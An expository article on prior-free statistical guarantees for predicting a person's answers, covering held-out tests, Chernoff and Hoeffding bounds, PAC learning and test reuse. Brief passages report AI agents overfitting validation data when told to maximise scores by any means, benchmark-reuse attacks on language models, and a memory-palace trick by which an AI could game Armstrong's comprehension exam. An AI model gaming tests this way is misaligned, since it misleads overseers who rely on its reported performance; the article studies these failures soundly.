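# Prior-free statistical guarantees about a person's beliefs from randomly sampled questions

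## What would it mean to certify a person's beliefs without a prior?

A statistical guarantee about a person's beliefs is a numerical limit on how often a description of that person is wrong, with a stated chance that the limit fails. The usual method is to ask the person some questions, compare the answers with the description's predictions, and infer how often the description would be wrong on the questions nobody asked. The guarantee is prior-free if it holds whatever the person believes, so nobody has to assign probabilities to possible beliefs beforehand. The subject draws on sampling theory, machine learning and preference elicitation (asking people questions to learn what they prefer, usually to choose for them). It matters in practice whenever a person or software acts on someone's behalf without asking each time.

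Suppose a software assistant can take any of 10,000 actions for a woman named Ana, such as deleting a file, moving money between her accounts or replying to her landlord. It could ask her about each action, "Do you expect this to cause harm?", and she would answer yes or no. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), people took an average of 7.5 to 9.8 seconds, depending on the case, to choose which of two patients should get a kidney. At that pace, Ana would need 21 to 27 hours to answer all 10,000 questions. So the assistant asks about a few hundred actions and, for the rest, relies on a predictor, meaning any rule or model that guesses her answer. Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, a short note on AI alignment, starts from nearly the same situation, in which a powerful but not especially reliable system predicts human answers to yes-or-no questions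 and its users want to act on the predictions only where they are reliable.

An error rate needs a list of questions and also the probabilities with which they come up. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, propose a test of whether any agent, human or machine, understands a subject, and they define the subject in just this way, as a set of questions with a probability distribution over it. For Ana, that pair is the question pool. Write D for the pool, a(q) for Ana's answer to question q and h(q) for the predictor's guess. The error rate is then

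err(h) = Pr[h(q) ≠ a(q)], with q drawn from D.

If all 10,000 questions are equally likely, a predictor that gets Ana's answers to 500 of them wrong has an error rate of 5%. But if the assistant deletes files fifty times a day and moves money once a month, weighting the questions to match these frequencies gives the same predictor a different error rate, even though Ana's answers haven't changed.

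### Answers, facts and beliefs

The phrase "certify what Ana believes" can refer to three different claims. The first is that the predictor gives the answers Ana would give. The second is that Ana's answers are correct, so that the actions she expects to cause harm are the ones that would. The third is that someone has identified the hidden belief that produces her answers.

Ana's answers are enough to check whether the predictor agrees with her, but checking whether she is correct requires knowing what the actions do, and sometimes the only way to learn that is to let the harm happen. A predictor can agree with Ana much more often than it is right about harm. Suppose it matches her on 97% of the pool, and she is right about harm on 80%. The predictor is then right on between 77% and 83%, depending on how often Ana is right when they disagree. A predictor that closely imitates Ana repeats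 most of her mistakes, which may suit an assistant whose job is to respect her judgment but is a poor result for one whose job is to avoid harm. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's framework can express either claim because it includes a scoring function for answers. Scoring the predictor against Ana's answers measures agreement, while scoring Ana against the facts measures her accuracy.

The hidden belief is harder to certify because no record of it exists to compare anything with. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) make a parallel distinction for preferences in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. Accuracy there can mean recovering the utility function behind a person's choices, or finding a stand-in that makes the same choices in a large number of comparisons. Leyton-Brown and Shoham would deny that there is anything further to recover. They follow the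 pragmatist philosopher C. S. Peirce in holding that a concept consists entirely of its practical consequences, so that probing an agent's internal state adds no useful information to its performance on the questions.

That position is easier to defend for understanding than for belief. Ana may say "no" because she misread the question or is in a hurry, and later refuse to let the assistant do what she called harmless. A pragmatist can reply that the refusal is also behaviour and belongs in the evidence, but then the pool of yes-or-no questions was too narrow to settle what she believes. Random sampling cannot establish when people's answers reveal their beliefs. The guarantees below all concern Ana's answers.

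### The Bayesian route

A Bayesian method begins with a model class, the set of candidate descriptions of Ana from which it can choose, and a prior, which is a probability for each candidate before she has answered anything. Each candidate h assigns some probability p(A | h) to the answers A that Ana in fact gives. Bayes' rule makes the updated probability of the candidate, its posterior, proportional to the product:

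p(h | A) ∝ p(h) · p(A | h).

To predict her next answer, the method averages the candidates' predictions, weighting each by the candidate's posterior, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) explain in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. From a few hundred answers, this gives a probability for every unasked question, and even for actions outside the pool if the candidates make predictions about them.

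Bayesian inference relies on the truth being among the candidate models. A model class is misspecified if none of its members matches the process that generated the data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that more data reduces the influence of a bad prior but generally does not fix a bad model. Jewson also notes that the method's statements of uncertainty lose their usual meaning under misspecification, so an interval that should miss the target one time in twenty may miss it much more often. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, say the problem arises because a Bayesian agent's beliefs always stay within the range its prior allowed. They add that a catch-all candidate for "none of the above" would change the posterior substantially, so including one is more than a small technical fix.

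It is easy to choose the wrong class for a person's beliefs. Ana might expect harm from deleting recent files and also from keeping old ones that she has a duty to destroy. No weighted sum of "deletes the file" and "the file is old", with a cut-off, can reproduce that pattern, however many answers she gives. Keswani and colleagues simulated this kind of mismatch, with a person who decides by a small decision tree and a learning method that fits a weighted sum of features. Even with cleverly chosen questions, the method could do no better than the best weighted sum, whose predictive error stayed relatively high.

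A misspecified method can also be very sure of itself. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, wanted to know why Bayesian programs report near-certainty about doubtful evolutionary trees, and they begin with a coin-tossing example that carries over to Ana directly. Let her expect harm from exactly half the actions. The method has two candidates, "Ana says yes to 40%" and "Ana says yes to 60%", each with prior probability one half. The assistant draws 1,000 questions at random, returning each to the pool after asking it, and gets x yeses. The posterior odds of "60%" against "40%" are

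(0.6 / 0.4)^(x − (1000 − x)) = 1.5^(2x − 1000).

Each yes beyond the number of noes multiplies the odds of "60%" over "40%" by 1.5. If Ana says yes 506 times and no 494 times, the 12 extra yeses make the odds about 130 to 1, and "60%" has a posterior above 99%. Yet 506 yeses would be very unlikely if 60% were true, since that is about six standard errors too low. The posterior is high because Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with each other, and "40%" fits slightly worse.

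Both posteriors stay between 1% and 99% only when the sample contains 495 to 505 yeses. Yang and Zhu calculate that this happens in about 27% of samples of this size. The other 73% give more than 99% to one of two false descriptions, and with 10,000 draws the figure is 91%, so asking more questions makes the problem worse. Hoeffding's inequality gives a better answer from the same 506 yeses without any model of Ana. It relies only on the questions being drawn at random, and it puts her true share of yeses between 46% and 55% at 95% confidence, which rules out both descriptions. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* warns that in Bayesian comparisons generally, the absolute performance of the winner "may well be abysmal".

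Bayesians have good replies. Ana need not consider only two percentages. Autzen (2017), *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, analyses a close relative of this example and notes that a prior spread over every percentage leads to a posterior that concentrates on the true 50%. Autzen also observes that the trouble is usually milder if one candidate is nearer the truth than the other, because the nearer one eventually wins. But that may take a large sample. Yang and Zhu replaced "40%" with "42%", which is closer to the truth, and found that 14.8% of samples of 1,000 still gave the worse candidate, "60%", a posterior above 99%.

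Widening the class works well for a single percentage, but the assistant needs a yes or no for each of 10,000 actions, and there are 2^10,000 such patterns. A prior that treats them all as equally likely includes the truth, but under it Ana's answer about one action carries no information about any other. To learn about unasked questions from a few hundred answers, the method has to favour some patterns over others. If it favours the wrong ones, the original problem returns in practice, though not in the infinite limit.

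Jewson reviews another repair, which raises the likelihood p(A | h) to a power below 1 so that each answer counts for less. With a power of 0.1, the 506 yeses give odds of only 1.6 to 1. This removes the false confidence, but both candidates are still false. Gelman and Shalizi recommend keeping Bayesian models and checking them with non-Bayesian tests, which simulate data from the fitted model and see whether the real data look similar. Prior-free methods are similar checks that come with a numerical guarantee.

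### What a prior-free guarantee states

These methods make assumptions about how the questions are sampled, but none about the person. The predictor can be Bayesian, and its model class can fit the person very badly. *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities* (Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that tries to infer what people value from their decisions. It distinguishes agnostic guarantees, which hold even if the model class is wrong, from approaches that assume the class is right and offer no guarantee on how badly they degrade if it isn't.

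A typical statement is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of questions, the predictor's error rate on the pool is at most ε. Here ε (epsilon) is the tolerated error. For Ana's pool, with equal weights, ε = 0.05 allows 500 wrong guesses. δ (delta) is the tolerated risk that the sample was misleading. With δ = 0.01, an assistant that repeated the procedure many times with fresh random questions would issue a false certificate at most about once in a hundred runs.

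δ is a probability over the random draw of questions, with Ana's answers fixed. The Bayesian's 99% for "Ana says yes to 60%", by contrast, was a probability about Ana, and it depended on the two candidates. The prior-free statement is also weaker because it is an average over the pool and does not identify the 500 wrong guesses. Hüllermeier and Waegeman raise this complaint for a medical patient, who wants to know how reliable the test result is in her own case more than how reliable the test is on average.

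Three families of methods produce guarantees of this sort, and their outputs differ. Held-out testing checks a finished predictor against Ana's answers to randomly drawn questions, where those answers were not used to build the predictor. It outputs an upper bound on the predictor's error rate over the pool. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning uses Ana's answers to choose a predictor from the model class. It outputs that predictor, and a theorem limits its error. In the agnostic version, the limit is relative to the error of the best predictor in the class.

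Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers to each new question. For Ana the set might be "yes", "no" or "either", and the method fixes in advance the probability, known as coverage, that the set contains her actual answer. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that this coverage holds for any predictor, however badly it fits. A bad predictor produces large sets, so for Ana it would often give "either".

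### What prior-free still assumes

The first requirement is random drawing. In the simplest case the draws are independent, meaning that each question comes from the pool with the same probabilities, whatever came up before. Conformal prediction needs only exchangeability, a weaker property which means that reordering the questions and answers does not change their joint probability. If the assistant never asks the same question twice, its draws are exchangeable but not independent. Suppose Ana would say yes to 5,000 of the 10,000 questions. After one yes, the chance that the next answer is yes falls to 4,999 in 9,999, but "yes then no" is still as probable as "no then yes". *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) describes another way to get exchangeability, by averaging over two or more possible sources of independent draws. If Ana is anxious on some days and calm on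 others, and her mood lasts the whole session, the answers within a session are exchangeable even though each one helps predict the next.

Selecting which questions get answered removes both properties. If Ana skips questions she finds awkward, or the assistant asks only those it finds most informative, the answers no longer represent the pool. The usual advice for learning quickly is to choose informative questions, but an assistant that follows it needs a separate random sample for the certificate.

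The guarantees also hold only if a person's answers do not change with the test, and people are not perfectly consistent. Boerstler and colleagues repeated the same kidney cases over as many as ten sessions in two weeks. Participants departed from their own usual choice about 10–18% of the time on contested cases, and 1% of the time or less on the uncontested cases in the larger of the two studies. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports average rates of 6–20% in a similar study of more than 400 people, with higher rates for harder cases.

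Wavering of this kind counts as error, but it does not invalidate a guarantee as long as its frequency stays constant. If 2,000 of Ana's 10,000 questions are hard for her and she gives her less usual answer to them 15% of the time, then predicting her usual answer every time still gives an error rate of 3%. Drift is more serious. In the 2025 study, some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, and the trained models' error rates rose over time for the least stable participants. If a long run of questions teaches Ana a shortcut, or makes her think harder about harm than before, the test will have measured beliefs slightly different from those she holds when the assistant serves her.

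Finally, the assistant must use the predictor on the pool that supplied the test. If the predictor has a 5% error rate over the 10,000 actions, all 500 errors could fall among the 1,000 actions that involve money. If Ana then used the assistant only for her finances, it would guess her answer wrongly half the time, even though the certificate was valid. The certificate does not cover actions outside the pool.

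## How much does a test on random held-out questions prove?

Suppose the assistant finishes building a predictor of Ana's answers, then asks her 300 held-out questions drawn at random from the pool. At the pace of the kidney studies, this takes her 38 to 49 minutes. The predictor gets all 300 answers right. If its error rate were high, it would very probably have gotten at least one wrong, but this result doesn't prove that it is perfect.

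### A test with no misses

If the predictor's error rate over the pool is ε, its chance of getting one random question right is 1 − ε. With independent draws, its chance of getting n right in a row is

(1 − ε)^n.

A predictor that is wrong on 1% of the pool gets through 300 questions with probability 0.99^300, or 4.9%, and a worse predictor gets through less often. So if the assistant certifies "at most 1%" only after 300 clean answers, a predictor that is worse than 1% has less than a 5% chance of earning the certificate. Setting (1 − ε)^n equal to δ gives the general limit:

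ε = 1 − δ^(1/n), which is slightly less than ln(1/δ) / n.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so n answers with no errors put the error rate below about 3/n. Lowering this limit takes many more questions than raising the confidence. A 1% limit takes about 300 error-free answers at 95% confidence and 459 at 99%, while a 0.1% limit takes about 3,000 at 95%.

The formula does not depend on the size of the pool, so 300 questions certify the same error rate for 10,000 actions as for ten million. If the assistant never repeats a question, the formula slightly overstates an inaccurate predictor's chance of passing, so the guarantee still holds. For a predictor that is wrong about 100 of Ana's 10,000 actions, the formula gives 4.9%, while the actual chance is 4.7%.

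### A test with some misses

Real predictors usually miss a few. If the predictor makes k mistakes on n questions, the number of mistakes follows a binomial distribution, like heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Langford (2005), in his *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, takes as the upper limit the largest ε at which k or fewer mistakes would still have probability at least δ. That probability is

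Σ C(n, j) · ε^j · (1 − ε)^(n − j), summed over j = 0, …, k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j questions go wrong. With k = 0 this is the formula for a clean test. A computer finds the limit in an instant, and there is almost no slack in it.

Two approximations are common in proofs. Hoeffding's inequality adds a fixed margin to the observed error rate:

ε ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

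The Chernoff bound, in its relative-entropy form, takes the largest ε for which

d(k/n, ε) ≤ ln(1/δ) / n, where d(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

The function d measures how badly a true rate of y fits an observed rate of x. For a test of 300 questions at 95% confidence, the three upper limits are:

| Misses | Exact binomial | Chernoff | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 7.1% |
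| 6 | 3.9% | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| 60 | 24.2% | 26.0% | 27.1% |
| 150 | 54.9% | 57.0% | 57.1% |

The exact limit is never the loosest of the three, and Chernoff is never looser than Hoeffding, because d(x, y) is always at least 2(x − y)². Chernoff and Hoeffding nearly agree when the predictor is wrong half the time, but they differ greatly for a good predictor. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% from a test with no errors takes about 300 questions with Chernoff and about 15,000 with Hoeffding. Hoeffding's advantage is that it is easy to work out on paper. Both approximations also apply to graded scores between 0 and 1, whereas the exact calculation requires each answer to be right or wrong.

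Langford also warns against the shortcut of reporting the observed error rate plus or minus two standard errors. When a test finds no errors, the estimated standard error is zero, so this interval puts the error rate at exactly 0%, however few questions Ana answered.

### Ridiculous answers

A predictor that is wrong about one action in 1,000 has a 74% chance of passing 300 questions without a miss. Ana may not mind if the error is about archiving a newsletter, but she will if it is about emptying her savings account. Leyton-Brown and Shoham handle this with two standards. They score every answer from 0 to 1 and call an answer that scores 0 "ridiculous". An agent understands a subject if its average score over the question pool reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and its probability of giving a ridiculous answer stays under a much smaller cap.

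They choose the cap by asking how long the agent should be able to go without giving a ridiculous answer. A 95% chance of getting through 100 questions requires (1 − cap)^100 ≥ 0.95, so the cap is about 0.0005, or one ridiculous answer in 2,000. They reject a cap of zero because no finite test can distinguish an agent that never gives ridiculous answers from one that hardly ever does, and because people who understand a subject have lapses too.

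"I don't know" is a permitted answer, and its score depends on the question. For Ana's assistant, a sensible scheme would give 1 for matching her answer and 0 for guessing "harmless" when she expects harm. "I don't know" would score somewhere in between, since the assistant then abstains and asks her.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham's test draws n questions independently and computes Chernoff limits for the agent's average score and its rate of ridiculous answers. The agent passes if the lower limit on its score reaches the passing grade and the upper limit on its ridiculous-answer rate is within the cap. It fails if the upper limit on its score is below the grade or the lower limit on its ridiculous-answer rate is above the cap. Otherwise, the test needs more questions to reach a verdict. They prove that a verdict is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The limits used to pass an agent can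 each have an error probability of δ, because an agent that doesn't deserve to pass violates at least one standard and could pass only if the limit for that standard were wrong. The limits used to fail an agent each have an error probability of δ/2, because an error in either one could fail an agent that deserves to pass.

At 95% confidence, an average score of 0.9 on 100 questions shows that the true average is at least about 0.81. The same score on 10,000 questions raises that limit to 0.89. The cap on ridiculous answers is much harder to meet. No ridiculous answers in 1,000 questions shows only that the rate is at most 0.003, which is six times the cap. If there are none in 10,000 questions, the upper limit falls to about 0.0003, but three would raise it to 0.0009, and the agent would no longer pass.

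An appendix to the paper compares these figures with Hoeffding's inequality but omits the 2 under the square root, which makes Hoeffding's bound look weaker than it is. With the 2 restored, a score of 0.9 on 100 questions certifies 0.778 rather than the appendix's 0.727, and meeting the cap takes about 5.5 million clean answers rather than more than ten million. The Chernoff bound requires only about 5,800, so it is still the right choice.

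Leyton-Brown and Shoham remark that no school test can have this many questions. A machine can answer 10,000, but having a person mark the answers at $10 each would cost $100,000. Ana's case is closer to the school test, because the assistant can only mark the predictor against answers she gives herself, and her entire pool is 10,000 questions. With a pool that small, about 3,930 clean answers would meet the cap if the assistant never repeats a question, but giving them would still take Ana 8 to 11 hours.

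### Can explanations shorten the test?

Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose to save questions by asking for explanations. By an explanation they mean an exact procedure, such as a piece of code or a table to look things up in, which settles many questions at once. If the procedure covers a share p of the pool and scores s on it, the test only has to sample the rest. The certified average becomes

p · s + (1 − p) · L,

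where L is the lower limit from the sampled questions. In their example, half the pool is multiplication and half is literature, and the agent supplies its method for multiplying. Each literature question then does the work of four ordinary questions for the average score, and of about two for the ridiculous-answer rate.

Ana's explanations are the ones useful to the assistant. Suppose she says, "I expect harm from any action that deletes a file with no backup." This covers 4,000 of the 10,000 actions. If the assistant trusts her statement, 300 clean answers about the other 6,000 put the error rate there below 1%, and so below 0.6% for the whole pool. Without her explanation, reaching the same 0.6% bound would take about 500 clean answers.

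The saving depends on two assumptions, which Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge: that the agent used the procedure it described, and that it would apply it to every question the procedure covers.

There is fairly good evidence on how well people can describe their own choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked participants to make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that varied in nine attributes, and then to report how much each attribute had mattered. The researchers compared these reports with weights fitted to the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. This counts against the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's influential view that people mostly make up explanations for their choices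 afterwards.

But the saving requires a procedure, not just a list of what mattered. Morris and colleagues also asked whether participants had weighed everything together or used shortcuts, such as looking only at the most important attribute. Only a third to a half described their whole method correctly. Ana may well know that backups matter to her but be wrong that they always settle the question. Even if her rule is correct, she might not follow it consistently, just as people in the kidney studies sometimes departed from their usual choice.

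The second assumption has often failed for language models. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts, such as the slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and then to use them. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, the models misclassified examples of it about 28% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%, and they failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce or edit an example. A person who can define a slant rhyme can generally recognise one, so examiners give credit for the definition. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that random sampling avoids this problem, because a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should still score about 95% on further questions from the same source.

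Newer models have not clearly fixed this. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps a second language model, the observer, predict how the first would respond to altered versions of its input. It found no benefit from the original explanations of two Qwen models, with five different observers. It also notes that Mayne and colleagues reported a positive result the same year, possibly because their tasks were different.

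The assistant could check Ana's rule by sampling questions that the rule covers, but then it has to ask the questions that the rule was supposed to save. It would do just as well to add the rule to its predictor and test the predictor on 300 random questions. Her explanation would probably still improve the predictor, but it wouldn't shorten the test.

### One question from a vast exam

In *True understanding comes from passing exams* (2017), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considers how an AI could give a person real understanding of something it has worked out. A true statement may be incomprehensible or misleading. For example, "If you implement this strategy, the incidence of cancer will go down" is true of a strategy that kills everyone. Armstrong proposes that the AI brief the person, who then answers one yes-or-no question drawn at random from a collection too large for anyone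 to memorise. The AI is rewarded if the answer is correct.

One correct answer proves very little about the person's accuracy. With n = 1, the formula for a test with no wrong answers only rules out error rates above 95%. A single question works much better as an incentive, because the AI can't predict which one will be asked. Its expected reward is the person's accuracy over the entire collection, so it does best by preparing them for all of it. Armstrong would also hold the exam only occasionally and without warning, which keeps the incentive without testing the person after every briefing.

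Many of the questions would be too technical for the person to follow, so a second AI rewrites them in plain language. This AI never sees the new evidence behind the briefing and learns nothing from the person, so that it doesn't give the answers away. All the questions are ones it rates close to 50–50 without that evidence. The collection also includes the negation of every question, so a person who always answers "no" does no better than chance.

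A commenter found a way to cheat the test. The first AI could compress its knowledge into a short code and have the person memorise it as a memory palace, a set of objects in imagined rooms. The second AI could then "translate" a question about protein ratios into "is the third object in the memory palace a warm color". The person would answer correctly without understanding anything about proteins.

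Armstrong first replied that the second AI would have to write its instructions without any information from the person. After the commenter explained the protein example in detail, Armstrong conceded that the scheme could work if the person was able and willing to do it. He called it brittle, because both AIs need to know the exact sequence of objects, and suggested making them less certain about each other. He said the big unknown was whether memorised data would beat something like real understanding over a billion questions.

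No number of extra questions would expose the memory palace, since the person does answer the translated questions correctly. A random test measures performance on the questions as worded, and part of that performance can come from the wording. If Ana's assistant writes its own questions, "Do you expect this routine clean-up to cause harm?" may get a "no" where "Do you expect deleting these 400 files to cause harm?" would get a "yes". The assistant should therefore settle the wording before drawing the questions, and describe actions the same way when it uses the predictor.

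### Using the same test twice

The formula (1 − ε)^n applies only when the predictor is fixed before the questions are drawn. Suppose the predictor misses 12 of the 300 questions, and the assistant patches it with Ana's answers to those 12 and reruns the test on the same 300 questions. The score is now perfect, but the predictor is no better on the other 9,700 actions. The formula would still give "at most 1%", but the test would no longer justify that bound.

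Choosing a predictor after the test can also invalidate the guarantee, even without any patching. Suppose the assistant builds 1,000 predictors, each wrong on 2% of the pool, with mistakes on unrelated questions. The chance that a given predictor gets all 300 test questions right is 0.98^300, or about 0.2%. But the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is about 90%, and the assistant would then certify an error rate of at most 1% for a predictor whose actual rate is 2%.

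If the assistant writes down its list of K predictors before it looks at the test answers, it can correct for testing several by testing each one at δ/K. The chance that any of the K certificates is false is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so it is at most δ. For 1,000 predictors, a clean test must have 986 questions instead of 300, because the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of K. Learning theory uses the same step to handle a whole model class.

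Making a list in advance doesn't help if the test results shape the predictors. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 random attributes and labelled each example by a coin toss, so no predictor could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept 500 attributes that happened to correlate with the labels in both the training data and the held-out data, and combined them into one predictor. Its accuracy on the same 10,000 held-out examples was above 63%, because each attribute agreed with the held-out labels slightly more often than chance and combining them added up these small effects.

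The safest fix is to ask Ana a fresh set of questions for each new predictor, but she would have to answer many more questions. Another option is to limit what the developer learns from each test. Dwork and colleagues propose doing this with Thresholdout, a program that checks predictors against the held-out answers without showing those answers to the developer. If a predictor's scores on the training and held-out data are close, the program returns only the training score. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times. This prevented the false 63% in their experiment, but even with 10,000 held-out examples, they used looser settings than their proof requires.

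*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a similar safeguard for machine-learning competitions, a leaderboard that changes only when a submission clearly beats the best so far. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reduces the feedback to one bit per test, "improved" or "not improved". A limited number of tests can produce only a limited number of bit sequences, and each sequence leads to one predictor, so the union bound applies again. With 5,000 questions and up to 50 tests, the margin of error is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With Ana's 300 questions, the same formula gives about 10 and 19 points, which is too wide to be much use.

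In practice, reuse has often done less harm than the theory allows. Researchers who built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks found that accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to a distribution shift between the old and new images, and little of it to reuse. Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words, so they can contain little information about the quirks of a test set. But when they gave AI agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

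Reusing test questions is riskier when the feedback is detailed. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that if a benchmark reports several criteria and users can weight them as they like, the number of test questions needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks. When the attacker saw feedback on separate tasks, it ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials on average, compared with 49% when it saw only a single overall score. The paper doesn't establish how often this happens in ordinary development. Still, it gives Ana a reason not to rely on the good record of image benchmarks, which have thousands of test questions while she has a few hundred.

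The assistant should not look at Ana's 300 test answers until the predictor is final. If the predictor fails, the next test needs new questions and a smaller δ, because an assistant that keeps testing at 5% will eventually certify a bad predictor by luck. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. Part of its solution is to give test number t a fraction 1/(t(t + 1)) of the total δ. These fractions never add up to more than 1, however many tests there are. With a total δ of 5% and a target of 1%, Ana would have to answer 368 questions in the first test, 477 new ones if the predictor fails, and another 546 if it fails again.

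## What does learning theory guarantee when the model of the person is wrong?

A held-out test requires a finished predictor, so the assistant must first build one, usually by choosing the model in its class that best matches Ana's answers. Leslie Valiant introduced PAC learning in 1984 for model classes that contain a perfect description, and David Haussler extended it in 1992 to classes that don't.

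### When one candidate is right

Suppose the model class H contains 1,000 rules, such as "Ana expects harm if the action deletes a file with no backup or moves more than $200", and one of them gives the same answer as Ana to every question in the pool. Learning theorists call this the realizable case. The assistant asks n random questions and keeps any rule that matches all her answers.

This goes wrong only if a rule with an error rate above ε happens to match every answer. A single rule that bad does so with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. The class contains at most |H| such rules, so the union bound gives

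Pr[some rule with error above ε matches all n answers] ≤ |H| · (1 − ε)^n ≤ |H| · e^(−εn).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the PAC bound:

n = ln(|H|/δ) / ε.

For 1,000 rules, an error rate of 1% and δ = 0.05, Ana has to answer 991 questions. The calculation is nearly the same as the one for testing 1,000 finished predictors, which gave 986 questions because it used (1 − ε)^n directly instead of the slightly larger e^(−εn).

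The proof doesn't use the assumption that one of the rules is perfect. If a rule matches all 991 answers, the assistant can certify an error rate of at most 1%, even if every rule in the class is wrong about something. The assumption only ensures that the assistant will find a matching rule. If the class is misspecified, every rule will probably miss some answers, and then this bound doesn't apply to any of them.

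### When every candidate is wrong

The assistant can still keep the rule with the fewest misses. Write êrr(h) for a rule's measured error, the share of the n questions it gets wrong. Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between the measured and true error of one rule, and the union bound extends this to the whole class. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H satisfies

|êrr(h) − err(h)| ≤ t, where t = √(ln(2|H|/δ) / 2n).

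This property, called uniform convergence, means that all the measured errors are close to the true ones at the same time. The guarantee requires it because the assistant picks its rule after seeing the answers.

The agnostic guarantee follows in three steps, as in the lecture slides *Learning via Uniform Convergence*. Let ĥ be the rule with the lowest measured error and h* the rule with the lowest true error. Then

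err(ĥ) ≤ êrr(ĥ) + t ≤ êrr(h*) + t ≤ err(h*) + 2t.

The first and last steps use uniform convergence, and the middle one holds because ĥ has the fewest misses. So ĥ is at most 2t worse than the best rule in the class, whatever Ana believes.

With 1,000 rules, 1,000 questions and δ = 0.05, t is √(ln(40,000)/2,000), or about 7.3 percentage points, so the chosen rule is within 14.6 points of the best one. This guarantee is much weaker than in the realizable case, where 1,000 questions are enough to guarantee an error rate of 1%. Getting within one point of the best rule would take about 212,000 questions, far more than the 10,000 in Ana's pool, because the number needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

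A rule can satisfy the agnostic guarantee, by being close to the best in its class, and still predict Ana's answers poorly. Suppose the chosen rule misses 300 of the 1,000 questions. Every other rule misses at least as many, so every rule in the class has a true error rate of at least 22.7%. If the chosen rule misses only 30 questions, its true error rate is at most 10.3%, even if the class is misspecified. The assistant should therefore report the measured error alongside any claim that the rule is nearly the best available. An agnostic learner can choose a false description, as the Bayesian method did in the coin-tossing example, but its measured error would reveal the bad fit.

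The 10.3% limit is also higher than it needs to be. Applying the Chernoff bound to each rule at δ/1,000 lowers it to about 6%. Alternatively, the assistant could choose its rule with 700 of the answers and test it on the other 300. With 9 misses on those 300, the exact binomial limit is just over 5%, however many rules the assistant started with.

### How large should the class be?

A larger class is more likely to contain a good rule, and t grows slowly with the number of rules. Going from 1,000 rules to a million raises t from 7.3 points to 9.4. If the best rule in the smaller class is wrong on 25% of the pool and the best in the larger class is wrong on only 5%, the assistant should accept the wider margin. But for the class of all 2^10,000 possible patterns of answers, which can't be misspecified, t is 186 points, so the bound guarantees nothing.

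Infinite classes need another measure of size. A weighted sum of features with a cut-off can have infinitely many sets of weights, but most small changes in the weights leave every prediction the same. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, is the largest number of questions on which the class can produce every pattern of yeses and noes. For weighted sums of 20 features with a cut-off, d is 21. Agnostic learning takes on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² questions, with d replacing ln|H|. If d is infinite, no number of questions is enough for every possible pool and person.

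### Checking someone else's rule

Suppose a company has years of Ana's past answers and offers her assistant a finished rule. If the company claims that the rule is wrong on at most 1% of the pool, the assistant can test it on 300 held-out questions and accept the claim if there are no misses, regardless of the size of the class. But the company may instead admit that the rule is often wrong and claim that no rule of the same type does much better.

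*PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2026) proves that, for any class of VC dimension d, checking this claim of near-optimality takes at least on the order of √d/ε² random samples. This holds even when the party making the claim, whom the checker doesn't trust, can send supporting information. Learning a near-optimal rule from scratch takes on the order of d/ε² samples. With d = 10,000, checking could therefore take up to about 100 times fewer samples than learning.

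The proof compares two kinds of person on d questions for which the class can fit any pattern of answers. The first answers every question with a fair coin toss, so no rule can beat a 50% error rate. The second leans slightly towards a particular answer on each question, so some rule does a little better. The checker can detect the lean only by drawing the same question more than once and seeing the answers agree more often than chance. If the d questions are equally likely, repeats are rare until the checker has drawn about √d of them, as in the birthday problem.

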